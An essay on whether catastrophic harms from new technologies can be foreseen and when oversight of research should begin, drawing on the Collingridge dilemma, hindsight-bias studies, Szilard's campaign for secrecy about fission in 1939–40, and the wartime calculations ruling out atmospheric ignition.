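# Foreseeing catastrophic harm from new technologies, and when oversight of research should begin

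## What it means to foresee a harm, and why the timing of oversight is hard

Scientific research sometimes makes harm possible on a very large scale, such as from a weapon, an escaped organism or a chemical that damages the atmosphere. People concerned with the governance of science have long asked whether researchers can recognise such a danger before anyone has built an application, and when somebody else should intervene. These questions became acute with nuclear physics in the 1930s and have returned with genetic engineering, experiments on dangerous viruses and, most recently, artificial intelligence. Scientists have foreseen some real dangers and predicted others that did not exist, and for decades they overlooked the damage that chlorofluorocarbons, a family of gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, do to the ozone layer.

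Oversight means that someone other than the researcher reviews the research and has the power to require changes, delay the work or stop it. Disputes over when oversight should begin tend to be about whether a harm was foreseeable, and people use "foreseeable" in at least three ways.

### Imagined, explained, expected

Suppose a couple buy a house beside a river, just upstream of a bridge. In their third winter, ice jams against the bridge, the river backs up, and their ground floor floods. Was the flood foreseeable?

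A neighbour may have said for years that the river would flood the couple's house one day. She had imagined the harm, but people who live by rivers imagine many floods that never come. A local builder might have gone further and explained the mechanism: ice breaks up in a thaw, the bridge piers are close enough together to catch it, and the bank is lowest at the couple's garden. But a correct explanation can describe a flood that hardly ever happens, and a couple who guarded against every such flood would have no money left for the house, so they would also need to know the odds. They had good reason to act if hydrologists would have put the chance of such a jam at one in thirty each winter, but not if the chance was one in a million.

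In the strict sense, a harm is foreseeable when a competent person, with the knowledge of the time, could explain how it would happen and give it a probability too high to neglect. How high that is depends on the stakes. A one-in-a-thousand chance is tolerable when the harm is a wet carpet, but not when it is the loss of a city. A harm that nobody foresaw may still have been foreseeable, if nobody competent looked for it. Negligence law uses a similar standard. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) points out that in many countries a court may judge defendants only on what they could reasonably have known when they acted.

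### Accident, misuse and slow side effect

An accident is an unintended failure, such as a reactor meltdown or the escape of a virus from a laboratory. Foreseeing one requires tracing the ways a system can fail, and a complex system has more of these than anyone can list. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, observes that nuclear power and civil aviation have built up long records of minor failures, from which operators can learn something about major ones. But the worst failures are so rare that most people who run these systems never experience one. To compensate for this limited knowledge, engineers build in layers of redundant safeguards so that a single fault does not lead to catastrophe.

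A technology that works as its makers designed it to can still do harm if someone misuses it. The physics or biology may be clear from the start, but the forecaster has to guess who will want the technology, what they will manage to do with it, and how others will respond. These guesses are least reliable for versatile capabilities. *Social Control of Technological Risks* gives the example of genetic manipulation techniques, which can be used for many purposes. Research whose results can be used for benefit or harm is called dual-use research, and it now has its own rules.

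A slow side effect comes from ordinary, successful, well-meant use, often through a mechanism nobody knows exists. The same article lists several examples. In the 1950s Arie Haagen-Smit discovered how car exhaust produces the smog of Los Angeles. In the early 1960s Rachel Carson made public the build-up of fat-soluble chemicals in living things. In the 1990s Theo Colborn and her colleagues found that some of the chemicals Carson had written about also disrupt hormones, at much lower concentrations and by a different route, so a second hazard of known hazardous chemicals had gone unrecognized for thirty years. From cases like these the article concludes that a new mechanism of harm is a better predictor of delay and dispute than a new technology. An unfamiliar engine that emits a familiar pollutant is not especially hard for regulators to deal with, because the chemistry of the pollutant does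 not change with the engine.

The recognition gap is the time between a discovery or invention and the point at which those able to act accept its danger. Somebody has to find the mechanism of harm, and then the people with power have to believe it. These two steps call for different remedies. For smog, finding the mechanism took up much of the gap, since cars had been on the roads for decades before Haagen-Smit's work. More research would have shortened that gap. It probably would not have done as much for climate change, because scientists have known the basic mechanism for more than a century and, by the article's account, had confirmed its likely importance two to three decades before it reached the policy agenda.

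An expert's authority can also lengthen the gap. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* describes Kehoe, the leading scientific authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings led to a mistaken threshold for safe exposure. When a field defers to one expert, it adopts his errors, and an outsider who sees the danger has to overcome the expert's reputation as well as the lack of data.

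### The stages of research

Innovation runs, roughly, from research through development, production and marketing to diffusion into society. Brey (2017), in *Ethics of Emerging Technology*, who gives this sequence, warns that the process is not a simple line. Since oversight of research may begin well before there is any product, the early end needs a finer division:

1. Choice of question. Only an idea exists, and a colleague or an institution can steer the researcher elsewhere.
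2. Funding. A funder reads a proposal and can refuse it or attach conditions.
3. Experiment. A safety committee can demand containment or forbid a particular step.
4. Publication. An editor can ask for cuts or decline a paper, although the result already exists and its authors know it.
5. Release. A product, organism or computer program leaves its makers' hands, and a regulator can insist on tests beforehand.
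6. Wide use. Evidence about effects is plentiful by now, and so are the people who depend on the technology.

Brey argues that a technology is easier to change while it is emerging, because fundamental changes to its design become very hard once investors have spent billions on developing it in a particular way. But early reviewers have to rely on speculation about products and uses that do not yet exist. Forecasts of one to five years tend to be more reliable than forecasts of thirty, he adds, which is little help to anyone reviewing basic science, whose applications may be decades away.

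Research is easier to control than deployed technology. Public funders already review proposals and impose conditions, and they can impose a moratorium, a temporary halt to a defined kind of work. The researchers are also few and mostly know one another. *Social Control of Technological Risks* therefore concludes that control is strongest at the research stage, even though knowledge is weakest then, because the laboratory is where people first disturb natural processes they do not yet understand. This claim fits publicly funded biology best. The article holds that public agencies' decisions also influence private laboratories, but this influence is much weaker than the power to withhold a grant.

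### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the standard account of this difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) sets out the two conditions he began from. To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know that it has or will have them, and they must be able to change the technology. These conditions seldom hold at once. A technology is easy to change early in its life, when its effects are unknown, but by the time they are known, in Collingridge's words, "control has become costly and slow".

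His example of the dilemma was the car. In 1908 a government could have changed the car's design and use without much trouble, but it lacked the information to predict polluted air, lead in petrol or the car's effects on social life. Today these effects are well known, but hardly anyone has the power to undo them.

Technologies grow harder to control because they become entrenched. They come to depend on one another, so changing one forces changes to many others, and people develop an interest in keeping them. Collingridge also described a "hedging circle", which Genus and Stirling explain with electricity supply. To be safe, planners assume generous growth in demand and build large power stations to meet it. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply and demand rises, so the forecast comes true and nobody learns whether a smaller system would have been enough.

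The dilemma is false if it means that control is impossible. Industrial democracies have cut many kinds of pollution, usually after first letting the harmful activity grow. *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts these as successes, but adds that this approach works only if the environment can withstand the delay without sudden collapse or irreversible change. Catastrophes are cases where that condition fails, so past success in reducing smog and exhaust emissions is little evidence that they can be controlled the same way.

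Collingridge's solution was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, rather than to try to predict better. He followed the philosopher Karl Popper in holding that decision makers are always fallible, and he thought that in the early days of a technology they act under ignorance, meaning that they cannot list the possible outcomes, let alone assign probabilities to them. He called a decision corrigible if a mistake would be found quickly and cheaply, do little damage in the meantime, and cost little to fix. He therefore favored many small units over a few huge ones, and treated long lead times, high capital costs and dependence on special infrastructure as warning signs. He found these in nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. He conceded that flexibility is expensive because it means giving up economies of scale.

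Croy replies that Collingridge needs the foresight he has ruled out, because how much a developer should spend on being able to correct mistakes depends on how frequent and how grave the mistakes will be. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution from cars, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring it either. Croy also doubts that ignorance is ever that complete. The consequences of the electric car in 1990 were much easier to forecast than those of the petrol car in 1908, and most technologies lie somewhere between complete ignorance and knowledge that comes too late. He would settle for keeping some correctable options among those under development.

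His objection is most serious when the harm is catastrophic. Corrigibility is good advice for mistakes that people survive, but an organism that spreads by itself after release fails every part of Collingridge's definition. Genus and Stirling report that he did say societies should avoid decisions they cannot take in small steps. But to recognize that an experiment is such a decision, somebody must already suspect what it might release. That takes some prediction, though not a full forecast, since it is enough to know that a step may be irreversible. The precautionary principle starts from a similar idea. It is a family of rules under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay measures against a serious threat.

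Later writers have mostly tried to make it safer to learn about a technology's effects by trying it. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel, whose proposal Brey summarises, treats the introduction of a technology as an experiment on society and sets thirteen conditions for it. One is that experimenters contain the hazards as far as they reasonably can. The Finnish think tank Demos Helsinki recommends that developers and policymakers test technologies together frequently. Both proposals suit harms that emerge gradually.

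### Hindsight bias, and how to judge a past case

Knowing how a discovery turned out tends to make the outcome seem more predictable than it was beforehand, which is called hindsight bias. Fischhoff demonstrated this in a classic 1975 paper, reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). He gave students in Israel short accounts of unfamiliar events, each with four possible outcomes. One group read only the account. Each of the other four groups also read a final sentence that named a different outcome as the true one, so three of them received a false ending. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the account.

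One passage dealt with the war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal. Students who did not know the ending gave a British victory a probability of 33.8% on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57.2%. Students told, falsely, that the Gurkas had won gave that outcome 38.4%, compared with 21.3% among those who did not know the ending. In all 24 comparisons, students gave an outcome a higher probability when told it had happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The endings also changed which facts students thought important. Students who thought the British had won gave more weight to the fact that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses than did those who thought the British had lost. When Fischhoff asked students in a further experiment to answer as if they did not know the ending, they still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points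 higher on average.

Attempts to replicate the work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public register of replications, records one success, with 890 participants and a moderately large effect, and two failures, in 2024 and 2025. Evidence for the bias extends beyond the 1975 paper, since Roese and Vohs count more than 800 scholarly papers on it, but the 10.8-point figure should not be treated as fixed.

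The closest parallel to judging past research is *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, an experiment on legal liability. Participants considered the same decision by a city about whether to take precautions against a flood. The only difference was that some judged it in advance, while others knew that the flood had come. According to Temple Law's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past* (2023), 24% of those judging in advance wanted the precaution, while 56.9% of those judging afterwards thought the city should have taken it.

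The bias leads people to judge too harshly those who raised warnings as well as those who ignored them. Fischhoff found the effect as readily when people were told a false outcome as when they were told the true one, so it should also occur when the outcome is that nothing happened. A false alarm, meaning a warning that proves wrong for reasons other than the precautions taken, will then seem more foolish than it was, and a danger narrowly escaped will seem never to have existed.

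Judging any case fairly therefore means establishing who knew what, and when. The "what" includes the mechanism and the probability of the harm, so an idle remark that something might go wrong is not enough. The "who" matters because a government cannot act on a danger that one physicist has worked out in private if it has never heard of him. For the "when", documents written before the outcome, such as letters, patents and minutes, are better evidence than memoirs, because people can misremember what they expected. Fischhoff describes a study in which people estimated, just before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, how likely various events on the trips were. When asked within six months to recall their estimates, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had occurred.

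## Nuclear fission: a danger one physicist foresaw and most doubted

Nuclear fission, the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus into two large pieces, powers nuclear reactors and powered the bombs that destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The physicists who first worked on it left patents, cables, letters and laboratory notebooks, so historians can often date their beliefs to within a few days. One of them, the Hungarian Leo Szilard, was thinking about atomic bombs in 1933, five years before the discovery of fission.

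### "Moonshine" and the secret patent

*Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) recounts that people had been talking about atomic energy for thirty years by then. In 1903 the chemist Frederick Soddy described the earth as a storehouse of explosives that perhaps lacked only a detonator. H. G. Wells put atomic bombs into a novel in 1914, and in 1927 the bishop of Ripon proposed, not quite seriously, that physicists and chemists stop work for ten years. All three imagined harm, but none could explain how to release the energy. Radioactive atoms give it off at a rate that no experimenter had managed to increase.

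In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the world's leading nuclear physicist, told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that anyone who claimed we could use atomic energy with present means and present knowledge was "talking moonshine". Results from his own laboratory supported him. The year before, two of its members had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electron volts (a unit of energy used for single particles), but only about one proton in a hundred million split a nucleus. With protons of one million electron volts, the machine used about six million times as much energy as it released.

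Rutherford was more careful than his famous word "moonshine" suggests. Around 1930 he privately told the secretary of Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence that nuclear experiments might someday matter to the country's defense. In a 1936 lecture he said that neutrons opened new possibilities, if someone could produce slow ones cheaply and in quantity.

The moonshine remark bothered Szilard, who had left Berlin that spring, after Hitler came to power, and was living in London. James Chadwick had discovered the neutron in 1932. It has no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel it. Szilard saw that if an element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two could set off two more nuclei, and so on, in a chain reaction. He later said that the idea came to him in September 1933 as he crossed a London street, though historians dispute the date. Other physicists also saw the possibility,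 but only Szilard tried to do anything about it. In 1934 the Russian theorist Lev Landau remarked that if somebody found a reaction that neutrons start and that releases more neutrons, "one is all set". In his Nobel lecture of 1935 the French physicist Frédéric Joliot predicted explosive nuclear chain reactions.

Szilard applied for a British patent in 1934 and asked the government to keep it secret. The Patent Office accepted it in March 1936 but did not publish it until 1949. Meanwhile, according to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, Szilard warned the government of a small but real possibility of explosives thousands of times more powerful than ordinary bombs. He also wrote in 1935 to Frederick Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, to propose that nuclear physicists in England, America and one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. He expected little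 from the proposal, writing that action would appear premature to many people "until it will be too late to take any action".

Britain's leading physicists thought Szilard's chain reaction was unworkable, suspected that he wanted money because he took out patents, and found secrecy in science abhorrent.

### Whether a wrong mechanism counts as foresight

On the first point the physicists were right. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, went through the patent on his blog Restricted Data and found "a germ of rightness" in a good deal of confusion. Szilard's main example was a chain with two alternating steps:

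- carbon-12 + double neutron → carbon-13 + neutron
- beryllium-9 + neutron → beryllium-8 + double neutron

Each step of Szilard's proposed chain reaction takes in one particle and releases one, so the reaction never grows. Each round would release about 3.3 million electron volts, compared with some 200 million from a single fission. The chain also needs double neutrons, which are unstable and which nobody had detected. Szilard mentioned a version in which beryllium emits two ordinary neutrons for each one that strikes it, which would have been explosive if this step did not consume energy. He came closest to the truth in a claim about chains of ordinary neutrons in "metastable" elements such as uranium and thorium, but he removed it from the final patent.

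Gene Dannen, who has studied the patents closely, objected in the comments that the double neutron was not a crank's idea, since Rutherford had proposed it in 1920. Wellerstein answered that it was reasonable to speculate about such particles but odd to seek a patent on a process that needed them. He does not blame anyone who dismissed Szilard in 1934 or 1935.

The atomic bomb was not foreseeable in 1934 by the strict test, which requires a probability as well as a mechanism. Szilard could explain the rest of the mechanism but could not name an element that would sustain a chain reaction, and nobody had grounds for estimating the chance that one existed. He correctly reasoned that a bomb might be possible if an element released more neutrons than it absorbed. This was less than a forecast, but it meant he knew which measurement to watch for. If anyone with authority had adopted it, this condition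 could have served as a trigger, which is a condition fixed in advance that starts or tightens oversight when it is met.

Funding might not have helped Szilard's research. He planned to fire neutrons at one element after another, but in Grace's 2014 *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Wellerstein doubts that he would have got far, because he was starting at the wrong end of the periodic table and was better at ideas than at experiments. Success could have done more harm than failure. According to Physics World's *Leo Szilard*, he was later glad that he had not begun the search in Britain, since Germany might then have been the first to build a bomb.

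By the end of 1938 Szilard had nearly given up. He had put his hopes in beryllium and then in indium, and both had failed. In the last days of December he wrote to ask the Admiralty, which held the secret patent, to withdraw it. A month later he cabled London, asking the Admiralty to disregard the letter.

### The number that decided it

An experiment in Berlin changed his mind. In the mid-1930s, Enrico Fermi's group in Rome had bombarded uranium with neutrons and mistaken the products for new elements heavier than uranium. They had been splitting the nucleus, but they and almost everyone else missed this for about four years because physicists expected a nucleus to lose a particle or two at most. In December 1938, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that one of the supposed heavy products was barium, an element little more than half as heavy as uranium. Over Christmas, Lise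 Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the nucleus had broken in two like a stretched drop of liquid, and Frisch confirmed it by experiment on 13 January 1939. When Frisch explained the idea to Niels Bohr, Bohr struck his forehead and said, "Oh, what fools we have been!"

Each fission released plenty of energy, but a neutron had to start it. The process could therefore sustain itself only if fission produced new neutrons and enough of them went on to split other nuclei.

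Physicists call this second number k. One fission leads to k fissions in the next generation, k² in the one after that, and kⁿ after n generations. If k is 0.9, a single fission sets off a chain of about ten in all, and then the chain dies out. If k is exactly 1, the number of fissions per generation stays constant. If k is 2, the number doubles each generation, passing a thousand after ten generations and reaching about 1.2 × 10²⁴ after 80. The total by then is about 2.4 × 10²⁴ fissions, close to the 2.6 × 10²⁴ atoms in a kilogram of the uranium that splits most readily. Half of the energy comes in the last generation. With a k of 1.1, reaching the same total would take roughly 600 generations. In June 1939 the German physicist Siegfried Flügge published a calculation that a large enough mass of uranium would react completely in under a ten-thousandth of a second.

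A chain reaction would grow only if k, the average number of new fissions caused by each fission, exceeded 1. k is always smaller than the number of neutrons a fission emits, because some escape through the surface and others are absorbed by impurities or by uranium nuclei that don't split. If each fission emits two neutrons, at least half must cause another fission for the chain to continue. If it emits three and a half, a little under 30% is enough.

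In the spring of 1939, two groups measured how many neutrons each fission releases. At Columbia University in New York, Szilard worked with Walter Zinn, while Fermi, who had fled Fascist Italy, worked with Herbert Anderson. By mid-March they had found about two neutrons per fission, which made a chain reaction look barely possible. The Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard* quotes Szilard's recollection that he had little doubt at the time that the world "was headed for grief". In Paris, Joliot and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski reported in March that fission releases neutrons, and in April they put the number at about 3.5. The true figure is about 2.5. The figure governments heard about was the French overestimate, which made a bomb look more feasible than the evidence warranted.

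### Two ideas of the conservative course

Szilard had raised the question of secrecy before anyone had the numbers. When he approached Fermi around the beginning of February, Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Szilard later explained that both men had wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the reaction would happen and taking every precaution.

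Fermi and Szilard were each following a sound rule. Fermi's was that a scientist should not claim what he has not shown, and in January 1939 nobody had shown that fission released neutrons. That is a good guide to what one should believe. Szilard's was that a person guarding against a disaster cannot wait for proof. That is a good guide to what one should do when needless secrecy would delay publication by a few months, but publishing a dangerous result might give Hitler an atomic bomb. Fermi took the danger seriously too. By one account he had roughly calculated the size of the hole that a kilogram of uranium would make in Manhattan, and in March he went to Washington to brief the Navy. But he thought that a chain reaction was unlikely, and that publishing was part of scientific morality.

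On 15 March, as the Columbia physicists were finishing their papers, German troops occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia. The physicists posted the papers to the *Physical Review* the next day. Three days later Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, pressed Fermi to withhold them. After a long discussion, Fermi said that this was a democracy and that he would accept the majority's wish, and he asked the journal to delay printing.

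After the first French paper appeared in *Nature*, Fermi thought there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard replied that the French had announced only that fission releases neutrons and had not yet published the crucial number, how many it releases. He argued that if Columbia kept withholding its results, Joliot would have to agree to do the same, because the Americans would know his results without his knowing theirs. Fermi was unconvinced, and they left the decision to George Pegram, a senior physicist and administrator at Columbia.

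On 31 March, while Pegram deliberated, Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian physicist, cabled Halban with a plan. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, so that the date of submission secured their claim to priority, but the journals would delay printing until it was clear that no harm would follow. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime. Physicists would give up very little under the plan, and many agreed to it, including Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft in Britain, the fission group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington, and the editor of the *Physical Review*. Bohr also agreed, although he doubted that important results could be kept from military experts. Only the French had not yet agreed.

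### Why the French published

Joliot refused. His team feared Hitler as much as Szilard did, but like Fermi and Bohr, they believed an atomic bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all. They were picturing a bomb made of tons of natural uranium, and they were right to doubt that one. Power stations looked much closer, and publishing first would help the French raise money to build them. Joliot also believed in the international fellowship of scientists, doubted that every laboratory would keep to such an unusual pact, and thought that manuscripts passed around four countries would soon reach Germany and the Soviet Union.

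Accident also played a part. On 2 February Szilard had written to Joliot that he might later send a cable about secrecy. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot and mentioned his own work on fission, but not secrecy. No cable came for weeks, and the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea. When Weisskopf's telegram arrived, they had just learned of an American press release that seemed to have already announced fission neutrons. It actually concerned the few neutrons released some seconds after a nucleus splits, a harmless side effect. As far as the French knew, the pact was the project of two Central European refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. Weart suggests that they might have found it more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them about it.

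The French team thought bombs were remote, but according to another post on Restricted Data, their patent applications repeatedly stressed that fission could lead to catastrophic explosions, and one was expressly for an atomic bomb. They evidently thought a bomb was likely enough to patent but didn't think the prospect justified secrecy.

Joliot's final answer reached New York on 6 or 7 April, and Pegram soon decided that secrecy was hopeless. *Nature* published the French estimate of 3.5 neutrons on 22 April. Within a week, German physicists and chemists had written to the education ministry and the War Office, officials in Berlin had met to secure the country's uranium, and a British minister had asked colleagues to buy up Belgium's stock. The French paper may also have helped start the Soviet program.

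A pact of silence would probably have delayed the German program by months. That might have mattered with war five months away, though nobody in April could know how close it was. Badash and colleagues doubt that anyone could have suppressed the news of fission itself, because several laboratories often make the same discovery independently. The neutron count was harder to obtain. Weart points out that only the Paris and Columbia groups were doing the experiment at the time, although the French and Fermi both believed that scientists everywhere were working on it. But Hahn and Strassmann had discovered fission in Berlin, and German physicists could certainly have counted neutrons themselves once they thought to.

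### How other physicists reacted

Badash and colleagues searched the record of 1939 for physicists' hopes and fears about fission and found that many saw the danger at once. On 25 January John Dunning of Columbia wrote in his notebook, "Here is real atomic energy!" The next day he noted that the reaction might sustain itself if fission released neutrons, and on 27 January his group agreed to keep quiet because of the international implications. At Berkeley, Robert Oppenheimer first "proved" that fission was impossible, but a few hours later he saw the evidence on an oscilloscope. Within minutes he suggested that fission should release neutrons, and he was soon talking of bombs.

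Other physicists overlooked the danger or found reasons to dismiss it. Physicists at the California Institute of Technology regarded fission as a purely scientific problem and continued their work on light elements. Frisch had not thought of a chain reaction until a colleague in Copenhagen suggested one. He then decided that it could not happen, because if it could, the world's deposits of uranium ore would no longer exist. His argument was sound for ore but did not apply to purified or enriched uranium.

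Bohr had the best grounds for doubt. In February he had proposed that slow neutrons split only uranium-235, a light isotope, or form, of uranium that makes up 0.7% of the natural metal. The rest is almost all uranium-238, which mostly absorbs them. A bomb would need a large amount of uranium-235, and no one knew how to separate that much from uranium-238. In April he told colleagues at Princeton that it "would take the entire efforts of a country to make a bomb".

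None of this was secret. At a meeting at the end of April, members of the American Physical Society argued in front of reporters about how many miles of landscape an explosion would destroy, and a *New York Times* writer wrote that a tiny amount of uranium-235 could blow a hole a hundred miles across. Yet Badash and colleagues found no record that anyone at the meeting raised a moral objection. They did find physicists who refused to work on the bomb, but none refused in 1939, and most refused in 1942 or later.

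They explain the silence in several ways. Most physicists thought that if anyone ever made a weapon, it would be the next generation. Those who expected one sooner feared that Germany would build it first, which was a reason to work faster. Nobody had ever held a scientist responsible for how others used basic research, and physicists are trained not to speculate beyond the data. Rutherford had said in 1936 that even the most imaginative scientist could rarely foresee the ultimate effect of a discovery, and he had proposed that the government set up a "Prevision Committee" to look out for harmful applications.

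Badash and colleagues conclude that scientists have no more foresight than other people. Their own evidence suggests, more specifically, that many physicists in 1939 understood how the harm would come about, but most of them misjudged how likely it was and how soon it might come.

### From tons to kilograms

The doubters were wrong about how much uranium a bomb would need. In June 1939 Rudolf Peierls, a German-born physicist at Birmingham, wrote a paper on critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction. He hesitated to publish it, but went ahead once he was convinced that ordinary uranium would almost certainly not explode and that nobody was likely to separate the rare isotope, uranium-235, in quantity. In the spring of 1940 he and Frisch, who had moved to Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need a few kilograms of pure uranium-235, whereas earlier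 estimates had run to tons.

Frisch and Peierls described the bomb in a secret memorandum to the British government, suggesting how to bring the pieces together fast enough that it would not go off too early. They estimated its likely power at 1,000 tons of dynamite, which the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* calls very conservative. Officials formed a committee to study the matter but barred both men from it because they were refugees, though they served as its consultants. Bohr had pointed to uranium-235 in February 1939, so other physicists could have asked the same question a year earlier. Most had not pursued it because they thought separating uranium-235 was impractical.

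Bohr was right about how much effort a bomb would take. In late 1942, Vannevar Bush, who directed America's wartime science, pushed for a full bomb program that he expected to cost $400 million, but it cost about $2 billion.

### Censorship by physicists

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but American journals continued to print papers on it. Szilard asked the new federal Advisory Committee on Uranium to act, and suggested that young physicists who stopped publishing should receive extra pay, because they still had reputations to build. In April 1940 an admiral at one of the committee's meetings told him that physicists could censor themselves if they wished, but that the government would do nothing.

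So Szilard asked authors one by one to withhold their work. He held back his own paper of February 1940, which argued that a reactor would probably work, and persuaded Anderson to withhold a doctoral thesis already in proof. Anderson and Fermi had also found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it a good moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard suggested keeping this result secret, but he complied when Pegram asked him to. Later that year German scientists measured carbon's absorption themselves, got the wrong result, and committed their program to heavy water, of which they never had enough.

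In late May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that uranium-238 in a reactor would turn into a new element that would also split. The element was plutonium, and Turner had unknowingly described the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard persuaded him to delay publication. But on 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from two Berkeley physicists who had observed the first step of the same process without recognizing its connection to fission.

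Physicists as far away as Britain protested, and their protests helped settle the matter. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who had just joined the National Academy of Sciences, had already arranged to become chairman of a subcommittee on uranium publications. On his own initiative, he asked journal editors to send him every paper on fission before printing it, and they agreed. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that six months earlier he would have opposed any such thing. France was falling, and within a few weeks the control of American fission research was total. According to Inference, the letters in which Glenn Seaborg's group reported the discovery of plutonium, submitted after the work of December 1940, did not appear in print until after the war.

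Breit's committee was oversight in the full sense because people other than a paper's authors could delay it, though only with the editors' consent. The committee reviewed papers at publication, after the experiments were over, and it came too late to stop the Berkeley letter. The carbon measurement and Turner's paper had stayed unpublished because Pegram and Szilard had already asked their authors to wait.

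### What Szilard's warnings achieved

The usual account presents Szilard as a prophet. Bernstein (1987) notes in *Leo Szilard* that his idea came five years before the discovery of fission, nine before the first reactor and twelve before the bomb. In August 1939 Szilard also drafted the letter in which Albert Einstein told President Roosevelt that such bombs might be possible. Physics World says the letter eventually led to the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the bombs.

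Katja Grace examined this story in 2015 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wanted to know if someone really had predicted a disruptive technology years ahead and reduced its risk. MIRI's *New report* summarizes her conclusions, with the caution that nobody had separately vetted them. She concluded that Szilard made several important predictions that came true. His patent may have been meant to keep the idea secret or to bring it to the military's attention, but it did neither. His efforts to stop publication worked better, and on balance they probably slowed the German program. This may have made little difference, because that program fell far behind the American one for other reasons. Weart rates the secrecy higher, and thinks that publishing the carbon figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. The two judgments are compatible, since the wrong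 figure for carbon helped hold the Germans back, but neither can be tested.

Wellerstein argued in his interview with Grace that most popular accounts play down Szilard's errors and exaggerate the importance of Einstein's letter. The letter led to the small uranium committee that Szilard found so slow, and by about 1941 American officials had concluded that a bomb was probably too difficult to be worth the effort. They changed their minds because of a report in which the British committee that had taken up Frisch and Peierls's calculation argued that the United States could build a bomb without great difficulty. The American committee's chairman did not pass the report on. A British emissary came to find out what had happened to it and ended up persuading Bush, who took control of the research and sped it up. Wellerstein doubts that the bomb would have come much sooner or later if Einstein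 had never written.

He gives Szilard more credit for having thought about chain reactions for five years, which prepared him to see what fission meant as soon as he heard of it, while others had to catch up. He also thinks the failed campaign of 1939 got physicists used to the idea that someone might review their papers for danger before publication. Breit's committee grew out of that idea. Civilian officials then took over the review system, and the Army turned it into military secrecy, although the physicists who began it had expected it to be temporary.

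## Atmospheric ignition and particle colliders: catastrophes ruled out by calculation

Szilard could explain how an atomic bomb might work, but he could not estimate whether one was possible. In several later cases, someone suggested that an experiment might destroy the Earth, and physicists were able to work out what that would require and concluded that it could not happen. Nuclear explosions have not set fire to the air, and the two colliders that worried people have run for years without harm. People still disagree about how far to trust such a calculation before the experiment, when a mistake could kill everyone, and about who should check it.

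### Setting fire to the air

During the wartime bomb project, Edward Teller worried that the heat of a fission explosion might start runaway fusion of light nuclei in the atmosphere. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* reports that he took the problem to other physicists, including Hans Bethe, who headed the project's theoretical division. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can react and release energy. If that energy heated the neighboring air enough to cause more reactions, they would spread around the world.

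Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the case against atmospheric ignition in a secret report of August 1946. They compared how fast burning air would gain energy from reactions between nitrogen nuclei with how fast it would lose energy as radiation. Electrons pick up energy from the fast nuclei and radiate it away. Because air is very transparent to this radiation, the radiation escapes instead of keeping the air hot. The fire can spread only if the reactions supply energy faster than the electrons radiate it.

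Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with one another, so the three physicists assumed the worst wherever they were unsure. They assumed that one nitrogen nucleus presents a target area of two barns to another, although the areas measured for neutrons striking nitrogen reached only about an eighth of a barn. Even so, they found that "energy losses to radiation always overcompensate the gains" (quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*).

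One worrying result was that the margin of safety shrank as the air got hotter. At about 10 million electron volts, or more than a hundred billion degrees, energy losses exceeded gains by only a small factor. But heating enough air to that temperature would take a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic meters, far larger than any then planned. Radiation leaving so large a fireball would also collide with hot electrons and carry off still more of their energy.

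They concluded that their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, and that further work was highly desirable. Baum (2014), in *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*, takes this caution as a sign that the risk gave physicists pause before the Trinity test, the first nuclear explosion. But Trinity took place in July 1945, a year before the date on the report. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an earlier version in 1943, but it is known only from references to it, so it is unclear how much of the argument they had worked out before the test. Teller told Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the physicists had been extrapolating further from known facts before Trinity.

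The best-known estimate of the risk of atmospheric ignition, three in a million, is probably worthless. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) traces it to a magazine interview with Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders. Compton reportedly said that he would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had been higher than three in a million, and that calculation had put it slightly lower. The 1946 report gives no probability and nothing from which to derive one. When Kent inquired in 2000, Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up and that it was "far, far too large".

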